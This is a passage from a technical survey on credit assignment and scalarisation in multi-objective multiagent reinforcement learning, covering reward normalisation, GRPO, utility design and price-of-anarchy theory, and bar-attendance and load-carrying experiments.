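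Scalarising first is sometimes the worse choice. In *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations*, Yliniemi, Wilson and Tumer (2015) used an evolutionary algorithm that ranks outcomes by dominance. They found that differencing before ranking worked well, but that ranking first had "catastrophic effects" because one agent rarely changes the team's rank.

Thakar and colleagues also subtract last, but they use the hypervolume of a whole set of outcomes. They evolve a population of teams and credit each agent's policy with the hypervolume that the non-dominated set loses when a default policy replaces the agent's own. If the set contains one team and the reference point is zero, the credit is the difference of products, which is 0.025 in the example above. If the set also contains a second team that scores (0.3, 0.9), the same agent receives 0.04 for the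 same contribution, because the credit depends on the other outcomes in the set.

Thakar argues that scalarising in advance imposes preferences on the agents. The hypervolume method avoids this by using no weights. That suits a designer who wants a whole front to choose from, but the designer cannot use it to steer the agents towards a particular trade-off.

### Normalising

Objectives come in different units, so experimenters often rescale each one by its range:

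$$r_c^{\text{norm}} = \frac{r_c - r_c^{\min}}{r_c^{\max} - r_c^{\min}} .$$

Giving the normalised score a weight of $w_c$ is equivalent to giving the original score a weight of $w_c$ divided by that score's range. The exchange rate therefore depends on the ranges as much as on the weights, and local, global and difference rewards have different ranges.

Mannion and colleagues publish the ranges they used for a simulated beach, where tourists choose sections and the system is scored on capacity (how well attendance suits each section) and mixture (how evenly two types of tourist mix). They gave both objectives a weight of 0.5. For difference rewards, they subtracted the counterfactual on each objective, normalised by the range of the differences, and then applied the weights. Dividing the range of capacity by the range of mixture gives the exchange rate at equal weights. The rates in this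 table are calculated from the published constants, not taken from the paper's results.

| Reward | Range of capacity, experiment 1 | Range of mixture, experiment 1 | Capacity worth one unit of mixture, experiment 1 | Capacity worth one unit of mixture, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local, L | 1.105 | 0.101 | 10.9 | 18.2 |
| Global, G | 4.416 | 0.460 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Difference, D | 0.852 | 0.135 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

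In experiment 1, one unit of mixture is worth about 9.6 units of capacity under the global reward and about 6.3 under the difference reward. A single tourist can change mixture by up to 29% of its system-wide range, but capacity by only up to 19%. Normalising the difference reward divides each objective by the range of change one tourist can cause, so it shrinks mixture relative to capacity.

The difference reward is still aligned with a global reward, but one with different weights from those the designer chose. Equal weights under D give the same exchange rate as weights of 0.40 on mixture and 0.60 on capacity under G. In experiment 2, which has twice as many tourists, the equivalent weights are 0.31 and 0.69.

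Mannion and colleagues also list every Pareto-optimal outcome, so we can work out which one each exchange rate selects. In experiment 1, the rate under G selects an outcome with a capacity score of 4.163 and a mixture score of 0.447, while the rate under D selects one with scores of 4.218 and 0.441. In experiment 2, the selected outcome moves from (7.189, 0.452) under G to (7.229, 0.447) under D. These changes are all below 1.5%, so the altered exchange rate does little harm here. The Pareto front has a sharp corner near these outcomes, so a wide range of exchange rates selects something close to it. On a smoother front, more than halving the exchange rate, as in experiment 2, could move the outcome much further.

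The designer can prevent the problem by normalising every type of reward with the ranges of G. The minimum then cancels in the subtraction, and each difference is divided by the same constant as the team's score. For products, dividing a score by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. But moving zero can change the ranking, and rescaling the differences moves it.

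### Normalising by recent results

Some training methods rescale rewards by the spread of recent results instead of a fixed range, so the exchange rate between objectives can change during learning. Much of the recent evidence comes from training single language models, where no credit is divided among agents, so it shows the effect of rescaling on its own.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of this kind, a model writes several answers to the same question. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several objectives, practitioners usually add the rewards before this step. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the objectives whose rewards vary most then dominate. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, its formula gives correlations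 of 0.20 and 0.98 with the training signal. Normalising each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When they added the rewards before normalising, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model produced a simple English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. When they normalised each reward separately before adding them, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66.

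Normalising each objective separately does not fully restore the designer's weights. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) points out that an objective affects training only in groups where the answers differ on it. If every answer to a question is short enough, the length reward contributes nothing for that question. The gap between success and failure also varies with how many answers succeed. In a group of 16, it is about 2 standard deviations when half succeed and about 4 when 15 do.

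In *GDPO* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether changing the weights changes behaviour. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), with one reward for correctness and one for length. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by only 0.2 percentage points when they added the rewards before normalising, and by 0.6 points when they normalised each reward separately. The share clearly rose only when they cut the weight to a quarter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being the easier aim, since the model quickly learned to write short answers whatever the weight.

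Their remedy was to give the length reward only for correct answers. The share of overlong answers then rose steadily as the length reward's weight fell, so the weights had a more predictable effect. The remedy changed the reward function itself in a way that adjusting the original weights could not.

With several agents, the same stated weights could produce different exchange rates under G and D, even if both use separate normalising. The spread of G includes fluctuations from all the other agents, while the spread of D mostly reflects the agent's own actions. If the others make emissions fluctuate much more than cost, an agent learning from G will divide emissions by a larger number and so give them less weight.

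### Objectives that belong to the whole system

Some objectives have no local version. In Mannion and colleagues' simulated power station, a penalty for breaking the slack generator's limits carries half the total weight, but the local rewards leave it out. An agent with local rewards therefore learns as if the designer had given the missing objective a weight of zero.

A difference reward usually restores the missing objective. Suppose two plants each emit 3 units, and the system pays a fixed penalty if total emissions exceed 5. Removing either plant lowers the total from 6 to 3, so each plant's difference reward includes the full penalty.

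But with three such plants, total emissions are 9, and removing any one of them still leaves 6. The penalty is the same with and without each plant, so it cancels from every difference reward. The agents again learn as if the penalty did not exist, even though it is part of $G$. A penalty that grows with the excess avoids this, because removing any plant then changes the penalty.

### Outcomes that no weight selects

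Even if every agent receives the intended exchange rate between objectives, a weighted sum still misses the concave parts of the Pareto front. Randomising can fill those gaps, but *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the designer then has less control over which policy the agent learns. For example, an agent might mix the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). With equal weights, every mixture has a weighted sum of 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even split. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it does best by always choosing the first outcome.

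These flat stretches are normal when a single agent can randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for one agent and long-run average costs, the front lies on the surface of a polytope (a shape with flat faces) whose corners correspond to policies without randomness.

The members of a team may also be unable to randomise together. Suppose two agents earn (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if they differ. They average (0.5, 0.5) if they follow the same coin toss, but only (0.25, 0.25) if each tosses its own coin, because they then differ half the time. Without a shared signal, separate agents may therefore be unable to produce a mixture that a central controller could produce easily.

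Tchebycheff scalarisation can select outcomes in concave regions without randomising. The designer chooses an ideal point, and each outcome's score is its largest weighted shortfall from that point on any objective. The lowest score wins. For the earlier outcomes (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), with an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the middle outcome scores 0.3 and the extremes score 0.5. The middle outcome wins whenever the weight on the first objective is between 0.375 and 0.625. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights in this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, and they find that the weights control the result better than in a weighted sum.

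But it makes credit assignment harder. In the example where the team scores (0.6, 0.5) with an agent and (0.5, 0.55) without it, the largest shortfall is 0.5 in both cases. At equal weights the agent therefore receives no reward, while a weighted sum or a product would give it 0.025.

Yliniemi proposes keeping the weighted sum but transforming the scores. The transformation places the best outcomes found so far on a straight line, where they all have the same weighted sum, and gives a higher value to any new outcome that none of them dominates. This helps the agents find the whole front. But because the known outcomes all tie, it gives the agents no information about which of those outcomes the designer prefers.

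Hypervolume may not reveal any of this. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used a version of the submarine task with a concave front to compare a weighted sum and a Tchebycheff method, each at 11 weightings, with a method that learns many policies at once without weights. All three reached similar hypervolumes, but Shah and Jeewa conclude that the scalarised methods tend to favour certain regions of the front and often lose solutions they found earlier in training.

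### Scalarising before or after averaging

When results vary from one run to the next, the designer must also decide whether to average before or after scalarising. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the vector of total rewards from one run and $u$ the scalarisation. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two criteria:

$$\text{scalarised expected returns: } u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]), \qquad \text{expected scalarised returns: } \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{r})].$$

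The first applies when people care about the average over many runs, and the second when each run matters by itself. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time. Averages are enough for this commuter, but not for one who cannot be late on any day. Similarly, averages would be enough for a power company with an annual emissions allowance, but not for one with an hourly limit.

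The two criteria always agree under a weighted sum, but under a product or a threshold they can favour different policies. Most research on multi-objective planning and learning uses the first criterion, according to Rădulescu and colleagues.

Agents that receive a scalarised reward at every step may follow neither. In Yliniemi and Tumer's simulated load-carrying task, for example, robots learn from a product at each time step. Suppose a system runs for two hours and can score either (1, 0) in one hour and (0, 1) in the other, or (0.4, 0.4) in both.

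| Behaviour | Total scores | Product of the totals | Sum of the hourly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in the middle | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Alternating is better if the designer judges the totals, but agents that add up hourly products learn to stay in the middle. This example has no randomness, so the two criteria of Rădulescu and colleagues agree, and both favour alternating.

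Averaging first also requires an agent to estimate the true averages from samples, which can bias the result. For a policy that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the product of the true averages is 0.25, but the product of the averages from $n$ samples has an expected value of $0.25 - 0.25/n$. This is 0 for one sample, 0.125 for two and 0.2475 for 100. With a single sample the agent is in effect using the second criterion, and it approaches the first only as $n$ grows. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this bias made earlier methods need more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, and gives methods that don't need the extra samples.

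### Recovering the exchange rate

A designer with a simulator can check the exchange rate before training. The designer changes one agent's action while holding the others' fixed, and records the change in that agent's reward, $\Delta R_i$, along with the change in the system's score on each objective, $\Delta G_c$. After repeating this for several different changes of action, the designer finds the coefficients $\beta_c$ that best fit

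$$\Delta R_i \approx \sum_c \beta_c\, \Delta G_c .$$

The ratio of two coefficients is the exchange rate implied by the agent's reward. The designer can compare it with the ratio of the intended weights, provided the scores are in the same units in both. The designer also needs at least as many distinct changes of action as objectives, or many sets of coefficients will fit equally well. When the objectives are combined as a product, the exchange rate depends on the team's current scores, so the designer should use small changes around the outcome of interest. A poor fit means that the reward does not follow the system's objectives at any fixed exchange rate.

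In the power plant example, a unit from the cheap, dirty reserve costs 1 and emits 5, and an ordinary unit costs 2 and emits 1. Suppose one plant can also burn a cleaner fuel that costs 3 and emits 0.5 per unit. The intended weights are both 0.5.

| Change from running low | System cost | System emissions | Change in D | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on ordinary fuel | +1 | −4 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
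| Run on cleaner fuel | +2 | −4.5 | +1.25 | −1.75 |

Both objectives are minimised, so $\Delta G_c$ is the negative of each change in cost or emissions. Solving the two equations for D gives weights of 0.5 on cost and 0.5 on emissions, as intended. For L, the weights are about 0.07 on cost and −0.36 on emissions. The negative weight means that, over these choices, the plant's reward falls as the system's emissions fall.

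The two kinds of error need different repairs. On the beach in experiment 1, the exchange rate implied by D has the right sign but the wrong size, so raising the weight on mixture from 0.5 to about 0.60 would restore the rate implied by G. For the locally rewarded plant, the designer has to add the reserve's cost and emissions to the reward. Even if the rewards pass the check, the agents may not behave as intended. They may settle in a poor equilibrium or, like the model that Liu and colleagues trained, learn the easier objective first and respond little to the weights.

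## Theory: how good or bad the resulting equilibrium can be

Game theorists have worked out how poor an equilibrium can be when a designer chooses the agents' rewards, which they call payoffs. They call this work utility design. Most of it covers the case where each agent makes one decision and the system has one goal, the welfare $W$, which corresponds to $G$. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, contrast utility design with the economics of auctions and markets, where the designer has to find out what people want but can usually pick the most favourable of several equilibria. A designer of software agents decides what the agents want but has no central control over which equilibrium they reach, so the worst one matters as much as the best.

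### Potential games

In a potential game, a single function $\phi$ of everyone's actions tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent alone changes its action, $\phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff:

$$U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - U_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = \phi(a_i, a_{-i}) - \phi(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Suppose the agents take turns and each moves only when it gains. Every move then raises $\phi$. If there are finitely many joint actions, $\phi$ cannot rise forever, so the moves stop at a Nash equilibrium.

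An agent's marginal contribution is its difference reward when the default is for the agent to be absent. If each agent receives its marginal contribution as its reward, $W$ is a potential function for the game. This is because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so when one agent changes its action alone, its reward changes by the same amount as $W$. The outcome with the highest $W$ is therefore always an equilibrium, but so is every other outcome where no agent can raise $W$ by changing only its own action.

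### Three payoff rules for two drones

Marden and Roughgarden illustrate the design problem with vehicles that each have a fixed chance of success against a target. In an invented example with the same structure, two drones can each watch either a town or a forest for fires. Drone A spots a fire at its site with probability 0.8 and drone B with probability 0.5. If both watch the same site, they miss a fire only when both fail, so they spot it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The designer's two objectives are the chance of spotting a town fire, with a weight of 10, and the chance of spotting a forest fire, with a weight of 7.

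| Drone A watches | Drone B watches | Chance of spotting a town fire | Chance of spotting a forest fire | Welfare W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | Forest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Forest | Town | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10.6 |
| Town | Town | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Forest | Forest | 0 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

Three common payoff rules give a lone drone the full value of its watch, such as 8 for drone A at the town. They differ when both drones watch the same site. At the town, marginal contribution gives A what it adds to B's watch, 9 − 5 = 4, and gives B 9 − 8 = 1. An equal share gives each drone half of their joint value of 9, or 4.5. The Shapley value gives each drone the average of what it adds over the two possible orders of arrival. A adds 8 if it arrives first and 4 if it arrives second, so it receives 6. B adds 5 or 1, so it receives 3.

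| Payoff rule | A's payoff when both watch the town | B's payoff when both watch the town | Welfare at each equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 1 | 11.5 and 10.6 |
| Equal share | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.6 only |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 11.5 only |

With equal shares, the drones do not stay in the best arrangement. B earns 3.5 at the forest but can earn 4.5 by joining A at the town. A then earns only 4.5 and leaves for the forest, where it earns 5.6. The drones have now swapped places, and neither gains by moving again. With Shapley payoffs, they swap back, because A earns 5.6 at the forest but 6 by joining B at the town, and B then earns more by moving to the forest. With marginal contributions, A would earn only 4 by joining B at the town, so the drones stay in whichever of the two arrangements they reach first.

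The swap reduces welfare by only 8%, but it reverses the compromise between the objectives. The town now has the weaker watch, which a designer would choose only if the forest mattered more than the town. All three rules use the same weights of 10 and 7.

Shapley payoffs can do worse than marginal contributions. If the forest's weight is 4 instead of 7, marginal contributions have only one equilibrium, which is the best arrangement and has a welfare of 10. Under the other two rules, both drones watch the town, for a welfare of 9. A designer would want both drones at the town only if the town mattered more than five times as much as the forest.

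Equal shares can also leave agents with no equilibrium. If both sites have a weight of 10 and B's chance of spotting a fire is lowered to 0.4, each drone receives 4.4 when they share a site. B would receive only 4 alone, so it follows A. A would receive 8 alone, so it leaves. One drone can therefore always gain by moving. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing* (2014) proves that, among rules whose payoffs add up to the welfare, only weighted versions of the Shapley value guarantee an equilibrium in every problem.

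That guarantee can take a lot of computation. Marden and Wierman show in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* that to get the guarantee with local payoffs that add up to the welfare, a designer has to compute Shapley values. With 20 different agents at one site, each agent's value is an average over more than 500,000 possible groups of the others. If the agents are interchangeable, each agent's Shapley value is an equal share, which takes one division to compute.

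When payoffs are real money, they have to add up to the total being divided. *Compensation Design* (2026) studies payments from a limited budget to participants with private costs, and finds that in this setting even Shapley payoffs may leave no equilibrium. Software agents' rewards are only numbers, so a designer can drop the requirement. For example, marginal-contribution payoffs at the town add up to 5 rather than 9.

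### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Two ratios summarise how well a payoff rule performs:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{W(\text{worst equilibrium})}{W(\text{best outcome})}, \qquad \text{price of stability} = \frac{W(\text{best equilibrium})}{W(\text{best outcome})}.$$

The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both at most 1, and higher is better. Some papers, including Marden and Roughgarden's, use the reciprocal of the price of anarchy, so a guarantee of one half becomes 2. At the original weights, marginal contributions give the drones a price of anarchy of 0.92 and a price of stability of 1. Both ratios are 0.92 for equal shares and 1 for Shapley payoffs.

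A designer often has to choose the reward rule before knowing the sites or which of them each agent can reach, so theorists take the lowest ratio over every problem of a given kind. Marden and Roughgarden compare marginal contributions and Shapley payoffs in this way for sites whose value grows with the square root of the number of agents there. Marginal contributions allow an equilibrium with 71% of the best welfare in one such problem, while Shapley payoffs guarantee about 77% in all of them.

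### Improving the worst equilibrium worsens the best one

In a covering problem, each agent picks one site from its own list, and a site's value counts once however many agents pick it. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study rules that give an agent a reward of $v f(j)$ when it is one of $j$ agents at a site worth $v$, where $f(1) = 1$ and $f$ never increases with $j$. These rules are local because an agent needs to know only the values of the sites it can pick and how many other agents are at each one.

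The trade-off is easiest to see when at most two agents can reach the same site. The rule then has one adjustable number, $x = f(2)$, the fraction of a site's value that each agent receives when two share it. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the theorems give a price of anarchy of $1/(2-x)$ and a price of stability of $1/(1+x)$.

| Payoff for sharing, x | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
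| 0 (marginal contribution) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 (equal share) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Rewarding agents for covering the same site helps when one agent blocks another. Suppose agent 1 can cover site P or site Q, each worth 1, while agent 2 can cover only Q or a worthless site. If agent 1 is at Q and agent 2 is at the worthless site, marginal-contribution rewards give neither agent a reason to move. Agent 2 would get nothing at Q, and agent 1 would get the same reward at P. They can remain there with a total welfare of 1, although 2 is possible. With equal shares, agent 2 moves to Q for a reward of 0.5. This halves agent 1's reward, so agent 1 moves to P and total welfare rises to 2.

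Equal shares lower welfare when they lead agents to crowd together. Suppose two agents each choose between a common site worth 1 and a site of their own worth 0.49. The best arrangement sends one agent to the common site and the other to its own, for a welfare of 1.49. Rewarding agents by their marginal contributions leads to this arrangement. With equal shares, each agent gets at least 0.5 at the common site, so the only equilibrium has both agents there, for a welfare of 1. This is still a potential game, but the potential is no longer $W$. The first agent at the common site adds 1 to the potential and the second adds 0.5, so the potential is 1.5 when both are there, slightly higher than its value of 1.49 at the best arrangement.

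When up to $k$ agents can share a site, Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that a rule with a price of anarchy of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha > 1/2$, has a price of stability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + \max_{j \le k}\,(j-1)\,m_j}, \qquad \text{where } m_1 = 1 \text{ and } m_{j+1} = j\,m_j - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

Here $m_j$ is the smallest fraction of a site's value that the rule can pay each of $j$ agents there and still keep its guarantee (zero if the formula gives a negative number). The bound is exact, because some rule reaches every point on it. For large $k$, the formula gives these values:

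| Guaranteed price of anarchy | Highest possible price of stability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | 0.632 |

The last row shows the best worst-case guarantee that any of these rules can achieve. If P ≠ NP, as is conjectured, no fast centralised algorithm can guarantee more either when all agents have the same list of sites. The rule that achieves this guarantee gives each agent less than an equal share when several choose the same site. With at most ten agents at a site, each agent receives 0.418 of the site's value when two are there and 0.254 when three are. As the number of agents grows, both ratios for equal shares fall towards one half.

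Giving every agent the global reward leads to the same trade-off as giving each agent its marginal contribution, and the price of anarchy here is again one half. The two rules have the same equilibria, so their prices of anarchy must be equal, as *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes for resource-allocation problems more generally. Difference rewards make learning faster, but a designer who wants a better worst case has to give up exact alignment with $W$.

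### Giving agents more information, or less

A small amount of extra information removes the conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the best uncovered site on its own list with the best uncovered site on a wider list. The wider list adds the options of any agent that occupies a site the first agent could cover, then the options of any agent that occupies one of those added sites, and so on. If the best uncovered site is on the agent's own list, the agent uses marginal contributions. Otherwise, it uses the rule with the best worst-case guarantee. The price of stability is then 1 and the price of anarchy is 1 − 1/e.

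In the blocking problem, agent 2 has only the worthless site open to it, but its wider list includes P. It therefore switches to the rule that rewards overlap and joins agent 1 at Q. Agent 1 has P on its own list, so its reward is its marginal contribution. This is zero at the shared site, so agent 1 moves to P.

Losing information lowers the guarantee. Singh and Brown (2026), in *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, prove that if even one agent cannot observe one other agent, no payoff rule guarantees more than half the best welfare in covering problems. The blocking problem shows why the guarantee drops from 0.63. If agent 1 cannot see agent 2 arrive at Q, agent 1's payoff does not fall, so it has no reason to leave, whatever payoff the rule assigns for sharing.

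The guarantee falls further when several agents can see nobody else but remain visible to the rest. With three such agents out of 15, it is one quarter, which marginal contribution achieves. But if at least one agent in every pair can see the other, marginal contribution still guarantees one half. Singh and Brown's method follows *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), which uses linear programs to calculate the price of anarchy and find the best rule for any pattern of observation. For some patterns, a problem may have no equilibrium. Singh and Brown set the ratio to 1 in that case, so a high guarantee does not ensure that the agents reach an equilibrium.

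Covering problems have sharply diminishing returns, since a second agent at a site adds nothing. Singh and Brown also consider the reverse, where a site's total value $w(j)$ grows faster than the number of agents there. No rule can then guarantee more than $n/w(n)$ of the best welfare for $n$ agents. For example, suppose each agent can choose its own site or a common site, and either is worth 1 with one agent there. When all the agents are at their own sites, an agent that moved to the common site would also be alone there, so no rule gives it a reason to move. The welfare is $n$, but it would be $w(n)$ if they all chose the common site. With ten agents and $w(j) = j^2$, the welfare is 10 when it could be 100.

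The simplest rule, a local reward, already achieves this bound. It gives each agent the value its chosen site would have if no other agent were there. For tasks where agents have to act together, like the shared carbon-capture unit, a more sophisticated division of credit therefore cannot improve the worst case across all such problems, although it may help on a particular one.

### Whether agents reach these equilibria

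The theorems compare equilibria and assume the agents reach one. Marden and Roughgarden note that some learning rules tend towards the best equilibrium, but the time they need is either unknown or grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A price of stability of 1 may therefore be of little use to a designer with limited training time.

Agents may also never settle on fixed actions. Marden and Roughgarden extend their Shapley guarantees to coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of joint behaviour in which no agent would do better on average by always taking the same action. Agents approach such patterns over time if they use "no-regret" learning methods, whose average reward approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. These methods still need payoffs that stay the same throughout learning, but a reward estimated by a neural network changes as the network learns.

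However, the worst equilibria may be easy to leave. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) describes an earlier result that, in the resource allocation problems with the lowest price of anarchy, agents are indifferent between their equilibrium actions and their actions in the best outcome. In the blocking problem, agent 1 earns 1 at either P or Q. If it tries P once, agent 2 takes Q and the pair stays at the best outcome. Lowering P's value to 0.99 gives agent 1 a reason to stay at Q, but a learner with noisy rewards would hardly notice the difference. A plant that connects alone to the carbon-capture unit loses a full point, so the equilibrium where no plant connects is much harder to leave by chance.

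### Several objectives

A price-of-anarchy guarantee limits the loss in the weighted total, but not the loss in any one objective. If site P serves one objective and site Q another, the bad equilibrium in the blocking problem achieves one objective fully and the other not at all, yet still meets a guarantee of one half. Similarly, the swapped drones had a ratio of 0.92 even though their priorities were wrong.

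The ratio can also depend on the units of the agents' payoffs. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) give an example where welfare is the sum of the agents' own payoffs. Tripling one agent's payoff does not change the equilibrium but lowers the price of anarchy from 0.67 to 0.62. If welfare is the product of the payoffs, the ratio is 0.44 both before and after the tripling. This matters to a designer who normalises each agent's reward separately and then adds the results to score the system. It does not affect the drones, because their welfare depends only on the chances of spotting a fire.

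In a few papers, each agent receives a vector of payoffs instead of a weighted total. *Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (2015) extends the price of anarchy to such games using Pareto-Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better on one objective without doing worse on another by changing only its own action. *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (2018) explains that this extension is difficult because there is no longer a single worst equilibrium or a single best outcome to compare.

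The drone example shows how little this kind of equilibrium can rule out. If each drone's reward is a vector of its marginal contributions to the two objectives, switching sites always lowers one of them, so all four arrangements are Pareto-Nash equilibria. All four are also on the Pareto front. Both drones watching the forest therefore counts as a success by that standard, even if the designer gave the town the larger weight.

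## Small coordination problems with two objectives

Only experiments can establish where agents settle, because theorems about equilibria describe only where they could. The first experiments to combine credit assignment with several objectives used problems so small that the global reward is a short formula. An experimenter can therefore compute every counterfactual exactly and change only the reward between runs.

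### One hundred agents and seven bars

Yliniemi and Tumer added a second objective to the El Farol bar problem. Each of 100 agents, 70 of type m and 30 of type f, picks one of seven bars. A bar scores well on capacity when about five agents attend, and well on mixture when the two types attend in equal numbers. With $M$ agents of type m and $F$ of type f, making $x$ in total, its scores are

$$L_{\text{cap}} = x e^{-x/5}, \qquad L_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\min(M,F)}{7(M+F)}.$$

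An agent's local reward combines the two scores of the bar it chose. The global reward combines the totals over all seven bars. For the difference reward, the default is staying away. One agent's absence affects only its own bar, so the other six cancel, and an agent of type m has the differences

$$D_{\text{cap}} = x e^{-x/5} - (x-1)e^{-(x-1)/5}, \qquad D_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{7}\left[\frac{\min(M,F)}{M+F} - \frac{\min(M-1,F)}{M+F-1}\right].$$

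Yliniemi and Tumer rescaled the two numbers and combined them either as a weighted sum with equal weights or as a product.

As in the original problem, the best arrangements put most of the agents in one bar and divide the rest among the other bars. The scores below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| Agents at each of six bars | Agents at the seventh bar | Capacity | Mixture |
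|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (one of each type) | 88 | 8.04 | 0.468 |
| 4 (two of each type) | 76 | 10.78 | 0.462 |
| 6 (three of each type) | 64 | 10.84 | 0.455 |
| 5 (three m, two f) | 70 | 11.04 | 0.380 |
| 14 or 15 | 14 or 15 | 5.75 | 0.30 |

Local rewards again tend to spread the agents out, as in the last row. Suppose one agent there is choosing between a bar with 13 others and a bar with 14 others. Both are already too full, and the extra agent does slightly less harm at the fuller one. On capacity alone, the three rewards are:

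| Reward | Joining the 13 | Joining the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Local, L | 0.851 | 0.747 |
| Global, G | 5.750 | 5.760 |
| Difference, D | −0.114 | −0.105 |

The local reward is higher at the emptier bar, so it keeps the crowd spread out. The global reward is higher when an agent chooses the right bar, but only by 0.01, and if the other agents choose at random, their choices change it by about 0.18 from one round to the next. By the test used earlier for the power plants, an agent would need about 2,800 tries at each bar to learn which is better. The other agents' choices change the difference reward by only about 0.026, so about 60 tries at each bar are enough.

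In the experiment, each agent kept a running estimate of the reward at each bar and usually picked the bar with the highest estimate. Yliniemi and Tumer ran each combination of reward and scalarisation 30 times for 15,000 rounds. Agents with the global reward (G) initially explored in 10% of their choices and the other agents in 5%. Each reward worked best at the rate it was given, so the comparison does not put G at a disadvantage.

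Agents with local rewards performed badly under both scalarisations, and Yliniemi and Tumer expect no amount of training would help. Agents with the global reward improved slowly. With the weighted sum of differences, agents came close to their final performance after 1,500 rounds, a tenth of their training. For every outcome that local or global rewards produced at any point, difference rewards produced one that dominated it.

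The product of differences performed much less well, with agents improving only slightly faster than they did with the product of global scores. This is expected, because taking the differences before multiplying discards the terms that carry most of an agent's contribution.

### Twenty agents turn selfish

After the 15,000 rounds, Yliniemi and Tumer erased what 20 of the agents (14 of type m and 6 of type f) had learned and gave them local rewards from then on. The other 80 kept their original reward, and all 100 learned for another 5,000 rounds.

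The teams trained on the global reward, G, collapsed, but with the weighted sum of differences, the remaining agents adapted and the system kept almost all of its performance. *Multi-objective multiagent credit assignment in reinforcement learning and NSGA-II* (Yliniemi and Tumer, 2016) reports losses of 43% of the hypervolume with the global reward and 0.61% with difference rewards. The 2014 paper describes the same contrast as a 98.4% reduction in sensitivity to disturbances, meaning that the loss was 98.4% smaller with difference rewards. With the product of differences, the system lost performance only on mixture.

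The test is also easier than it sounds, because selfish agents choose uncrowded bars and the good arrangements need between 24 and 36 agents in the six uncrowded bars. Twenty selfish agents can fill most of those places while the other 80 accept the packed bar. If 50 agents turned selfish, the others could not compensate, whatever their reward. The experiment does show that agents with difference rewards could find the new arrangement and agents with the global reward could not, although it was available to both.

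### Fifty robots and one load

Unlike the bar problem, where each decision stands alone, Yliniemi and Tumer's second problem involves a sequence of decisions. Fifty robots attached to one load have to move it from one corner of a square to the opposite corner. At every step, each robot either pushes in one of eight directions or rests. The team should deliver the load quickly and with little effort, but these aims conflict. A local reward has little meaning when every robot moves the same object, so the experiment compared only G and D.

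For the first objective, the global score is the negative of the load's distance from the goal. A robot's difference reward is how much closer the load is to the goal than it would have been if that robot had rested during the step. For the second objective, the global score is the number of resting robots, and a robot's difference reward is 1 if it rests and 0 if it pushes.

Fixed weights did not work well. Friction holds the load still until enough robots push together, so a robot that pushes alone spends effort and achieves nothing, much like a plant that connects alone to the carbon-capture unit. When the weights favoured saving effort at the start, the robots learned to do nothing and never reached the goal. Yliniemi and Tumer got their best results by starting with all the weight on distance and shifting it steadily until it was all on saving effort at the end of training.

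Difference rewards again beat global rewards under each scalarisation, but this time the product did better than the weighted sum. The outcomes from the product of differences dominated those of every other method. The weighted sum of differences did about as well as the product of global scores, and Yliniemi and Tumer conclude that credit assignment and scalarisation matter about equally. The 2016 paper makes the stronger claim that credit assignment is "at least as important" as the choice of multi-objective algorithm.

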